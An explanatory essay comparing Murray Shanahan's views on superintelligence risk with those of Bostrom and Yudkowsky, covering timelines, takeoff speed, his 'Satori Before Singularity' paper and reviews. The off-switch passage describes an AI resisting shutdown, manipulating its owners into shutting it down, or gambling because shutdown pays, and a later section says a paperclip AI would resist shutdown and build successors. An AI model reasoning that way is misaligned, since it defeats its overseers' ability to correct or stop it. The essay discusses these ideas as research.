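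Shanahan later suggested that language models are engaged in role play. The philosopher Tom McClelland explained the idea to Thought Economics by comparing a model to an actor who has learned many parts, one of which is a conscious being talking about its consciousness. If so, a model's descriptions of its feelings are weak evidence that it has any. The idea also gives less reason to hope that human-like AI would be safe, because a model that can play a considerate helper can presumably also play a villain. In 2015 Shanahan wanted human-like behavior to come from a human-like mind, but a language model can produce the behavior without such a mind.

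Anthropic uses a written description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This is a sensible response to the difficulties with moral constraints. Explanations can guide a model in situations that no list covers, and a few narrow rules will block fewer harmless tasks than a long list would.

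Anthropic also wants Claude generally to put safety ahead of its other aims, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Explaining good values to a model does not guarantee that it will adopt them, just as rewarding the shield-collecting system for the right things did not guarantee that it would learn the right goal.

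## How worried was he, compared with Bostrom and Yudkowsky?

Shanahan was less worried than either of them. He thought superintelligent machines would probably not cause a catastrophe, but the possible harm was so great that people should start studying the danger at once. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought disaster was likely unless somebody first worked out how to give such a machine safe goals.

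Perkowitz reports that Shanahan judges the chances to be slim in the book, but "slim" could mean one in twenty or one in ten thousand. In Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, Shanahan says that human-level AI could have such large consequences that people "need to start talking about them now", even if it will not arrive for decades. When Hawking warned in December 2014 that AI could end the human race, Imperial's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* presented Shanahan as one of many academics with a "less pessimistic outlook".

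### When human-level AI might arrive

Shanahan thought human-level AI was possible but unlikely between 2025 and 2050, and more likely after that. He told a16z in November 2015 that nobody yet knew how to make it, or when they would find out. After reading the book, Perkowitz saw little reason to expect superintelligence in our lifetime.

Bostrom was hardly more definite. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he says "Nobody knows" when a machine will become superintelligent, and cites a survey of AI experts whose median view was a 50% chance of human-level AI by mid-century. If Shanahan's "unlikely" meant about 25%, his estimate was half the median expert's, which is a small difference for a forecast of this kind. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 for the singularity, but by 2015 he had repudiated parts of the essay, so it doesn't show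 what he expected then.

None of the three thought the danger had to be close to be worth working on. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) warns against confusing how severe a risk is with how soon it will arrive. If a sea wall takes thirty years to build, a town can sensibly start on it thirty years before it expects the flood. Likewise, the case for starting early on safety depends on how long the work will take as well as when the machines will arrive.

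The period that Shanahan had in mind has now begun. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

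A long time horizon isn't the same as human-level AI in Shanahan's sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' relevant experience on average. That is a higher standard than his "typical human", but it covers far fewer kinds of work. Even so, 24 years of his period remain, and "unlikely" now looks much too cautious.

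### How quickly superintelligence would follow

Bostrom expected the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it to take years rather than decades, according to Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, an article about Bostrom's book by an AI developer who knew both him and Yudkowsky. Goertzel also reprints the simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument, from the 1996 essay. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

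2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years. In 2008 Yudkowsky made a less mathematical point, which Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes. He asked how likely AI was to cross the entire gap from an amoeba to a village idiot and then stop at the level of a human genius. This is a good reason to doubt that progress would stop at our level, but it isn't evidence of how fast AI would go past it.

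Shanahan told a16z that he wanted to remain "kind of neutral". He thought a human-level AI would be able to improve itself, but he agreed with the journalist Tom Standage, another guest, that the improvement need not be exponential. Standage had suggested that a system twice as good might be 256 times harder to build. If "twice as good" means twice as fast at research, the second step in Yudkowsky's series would take 128 times as long as the first, or 256 years. If each step were only twice as hard as the last, the extra speed would offset the extra difficulty, and every doubling would take two years.

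The argument for a sudden takeoff depends on how quickly the research gets harder, and neither Standage nor the 1996 essay gives evidence about that. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) later argued that the growth assumptions behind the idea lack support. Shanahan's neutrality was the most defensible of the three positions. It was also compatible with his book, in which the transition "could be very rapid", according to Penguin Random House.

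### How likely disaster was, and what to do

Bostrom told the Oxford Martin School that most possible final goals would have consequences like those of the goal of making paperclips. As Goertzel reads him, a superintelligence would very likely lead to something as terrible as human extermination unless its makers met very particular conditions. On that view, even a 1% chance that human-level AI was near would deserve careful attention.

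Shanahan could agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that the risk deserves attention without agreeing about how dangerous superintelligence would be. To use invented numbers, suppose one person sees a 1% chance of superintelligence in the next few decades and a 90% chance that it would be disastrous, while another sees a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 2% chance of disaster if it comes. The overall risk is 0.9% for the first person and 1% for the second, so they have about equally good reasons to fund research now. But if somebody were about to switch on a superintelligence, the first would expect a catastrophe and the second would expect things to go well.

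Goertzel complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often argue that a terrible outcome is possible, then write as if they had shown it was likely. This is a fair complaint about any argument based on "most possible goals", because engineers don't pick goals at random. It doesn't apply to Shanahan, who claimed only that disaster was possible.

All three thought that making a superintelligence safe would be hard, though Shanahan hoped that a human-like design would help. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky had hoped around 2000 to solve the problem fairly soon, perhaps by himself, but came to see it as increasingly difficult. He worried about how to define what is friendly to humans and how to keep a machine friendly as it improved itself.

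Even designing an off switch turned out to be difficult. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* summarizes the results of a 2015 paper on the subject by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Suppose a machine can earn 100 points from a safe plan. If its makers score being switched off at 10 points, it will resist being switched off. If they score it at 200, it has a reason to alarm its owners so that they switch it off.

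If they score being switched off at exactly 100, the machine has no reason to resist or provoke them, but it does have a reason to gamble. A plan with an even chance of earning 180 points or nothing would normally be worth 90 points, less than the safe plan. But because the machine can get itself switched off and collect 100 points if the gamble fails, the plan is worth 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 100 = 140.

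Yudkowsky's institute responded by hiring young mathematicians to prove theorems about such problems, though Goertzel remarks that none of the theorems yet had practical implications. Bostrom wanted researchers to identify a final goal that would truly benefit humanity, and then work out how to build the first superintelligence with that goal. Goertzel adds that Bostrom favored heavy regulation, and perhaps leaving advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers, and that Yudkowsky said more openly that it might be best for a small elite to develop it in secret. Goertzel was building such systems himself and had an interest in opposing restrictions, so his summary may not be the most generous. Shanahan, by contrast, wanted a wide public discussion and opposed a ban on research.

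### "Satori Before Singularity"

Shanahan had been arguing with Bostrom and Yudkowsky for years. He discussed the subject with both at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in January 2011, and afterwards substantially rewrote a paper, published in 2012 as "Satori Before Singularity", satori being the Zen Buddhist term for enlightenment. He and Bostrom met again for a public discussion at the Royal Society of Arts in July 2014.

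In the paper, Shanahan asks what a mind really superior to ours might be like. He rules out minds that are only faster, larger or more numerous versions of a human-level AI. He looks for a limit that extra speed would not remove, and finds it in the way people think about themselves.

Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can wonder whether everything is an illusion. Descartes concluded that at least the thinker must exist. Shanahan thinks this reasoning leads people to picture the self as separate from the world, and then to puzzle endlessly over how mind and body connect. Even people with no interest in philosophy have a version of this picture, since they have a story about their past, plans for their future and a fear of death. He believes evolution built this picture into human brains because it helped individuals survive, and that a machine would not have to inherit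 it.

Shanahan illustrates the alternative with an example from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagined intelligent creatures that often split in two and merge with one another, passing on their memories each time. Shanahan makes the splits and mergers rare enough for the creatures to finish a train of thought. Such a creature would have no single life story to protect. If it reasoned as Descartes did, it might conclude only "there is thought" rather than "I think, I am". Programs could split and merge more easily than animals, because memories are much easier to copy, divide and join in a computer.

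Shanahan sees no reason why an AI without this attachment to self would want to reproduce or modify itself. If every mind superior to ours lacked it, the first one would not build a successor, and the expected series of ever more intelligent machines would end there.

Yudkowsky had warned that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, so it may seem parochial to expect a superintelligence to end up resembling a Buddhist sage. Shanahan answers that there may be few ways to build a mind capable of open-ended creativity. Such a mind may need a huge number of parallel processes that compete, cooperate and can all work on the same problem, as they do in a human brain. If so, creative minds might be much more alike than possible programs in general.

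Shanahan answers Bostrom's paperclip maximizer by separating intelligence from power. A stupid system could turn the world into paperclips by releasing tiny machines that copy themselves and convert carbon into clips. A superintelligent one might reach the same result by inventing better factories, which would take scientific investigation and some creativity. Shanahan says his paper is about the second kind of ability. The distinction is real but offers little protection, because a stupid machine could be just as deadly.

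### Would a selfless machine be safe?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, seems to conflict with Shanahan's paper, but both could be right because they mean different things by intelligence. Bostrom means something like skill at "prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general", as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes him, while Shanahan means something richer. A machine could be a brilliant planner with any goal, while a mind that had thought its way past the idea of a self could have a narrower range of motives.

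Even then, an AI without a self would lose only one of its reasons to survive and build successors. An AI designed to make paperclips would still resist being switched off, because it would then make fewer paperclips, and it could build a better successor to make more. This kind of planning only requires the AI to tell itself apart from other things for practical purposes, which Shanahan says an enlightened AI could still do.

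Shanahan's own example of Thích Quảng Đức illustrates the difficulty. The Buddhist monk burned himself to death in protest at religious oppression in South Vietnam, and his composure suggested a disregard for his own survival. But he pursued his cause with complete determination. A machine that cared as little about its own survival and was as determined to make paperclips would be no safer than Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

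Shanahan gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether we can imagine a mind beyond our limits, and spends most of the paper imagining one. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who reviewed a collection containing the paper, overstates Shanahan's doubts in *AI vs IQ*. Cave relates the paper to an old dispute over whether great intelligence brings good values, as Kant's followers argue, or is unrelated to them, as Hume's followers argue. He reads Shanahan as arguing that such discussions are hopeless because humans lack the concepts to understand such an alien being.

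He concedes that an AI might lose its attachment to self at any level of intelligence, so a runaway series of improvements could happen first. He also concedes that people could still build powerful and destructive AIs that never lost this attachment, and that the danger of anthropomorphism remains. He says he is not making empirical predictions, and in the acknowledgments he takes the blame for the article's "general air of craziness". Given these concessions, the paper gives little reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but it helps to explain why Shanahan was less confident than Bostrom about what a superintelligence would want.

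### The existential opportunity

Shanahan calls the singularity an "existential opportunity" as well as a threat. Penguin Random House describes this as a chance for humanity to transcend its limitations. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he goes further and takes "a more cosmological point of view". He suggests that it would be very self-centered to suppose that the story of matter in our part of the universe reaches its climax with human society. Matter might become much more complex, and better forms of consciousness might yet emerge. He asks, without answering, whether we should recoil from this prospect or rejoice in it.

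If human survival is the overriding aim, a future without people is a disaster no matter what replaces them. From the cosmological point of view, whether it is a disaster depends on what the replacements are like. A world of paperclip factories would still be one, but a civilization of wiser and happier minds might not be.

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a different test, coherent extrapolated volition. Under this test, a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as their wishes agreed. Superior minds could therefore take our place if people would want that after thinking it through. In his passage, Shanahan sets aside the human perspective, so he does not make the value of that outcome depend on our consent.

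More complexity would not necessarily make the world better. Shanahan recognized that something can be intelligent without feeling anything, and our successor might be like that. If it replaced us, the universe would contain more intelligence but perhaps no one to enjoy it. Superior minds could also exist alongside people, and nothing in the passage requires human extinction. Someone can welcome the opportunity he describes and still think it would be monstrous to kill everyone to bring it about.

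### Reviews and later statements

Reviewers generally found the book balanced. Library Journal, as quoted by Imperial, called it an "evenhanded primer", and John Wyatt of Tech Human called it a "thoughtful and well-informed assessment". Perkowitz, reviewing it with John Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace*, thought the two books raised more questions than they answered, but did not consider this a flaw. He concluded that there was "no need to panic quite yet".

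In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of a book by Stuart Russell, Dihal (2020) mentions in passing that Shanahan provided "only a short introduction to the field". Her main complaint was that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as unjust algorithms. The praise for Shanahan's balance does not answer that complaint, because an author can be fair to every side of a debate that gets too much attention.

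Shanahan's public position changed little in the next year or so. In January 2016 he told Imperial College London that even the most sophisticated robot "no more has a mind than your toaster does", but that it would be reckless not to consider human-level AI as a possible outcome of current research. He also recommended Bostrom's paperclip example as usually more useful than science fiction, which tends to give AI a human mind and make it evil. That October he spoke at the Cambridge Union, a debating society, against the motion "This House Fears the Rise of Artificial Intelligence", according to his list of talks.
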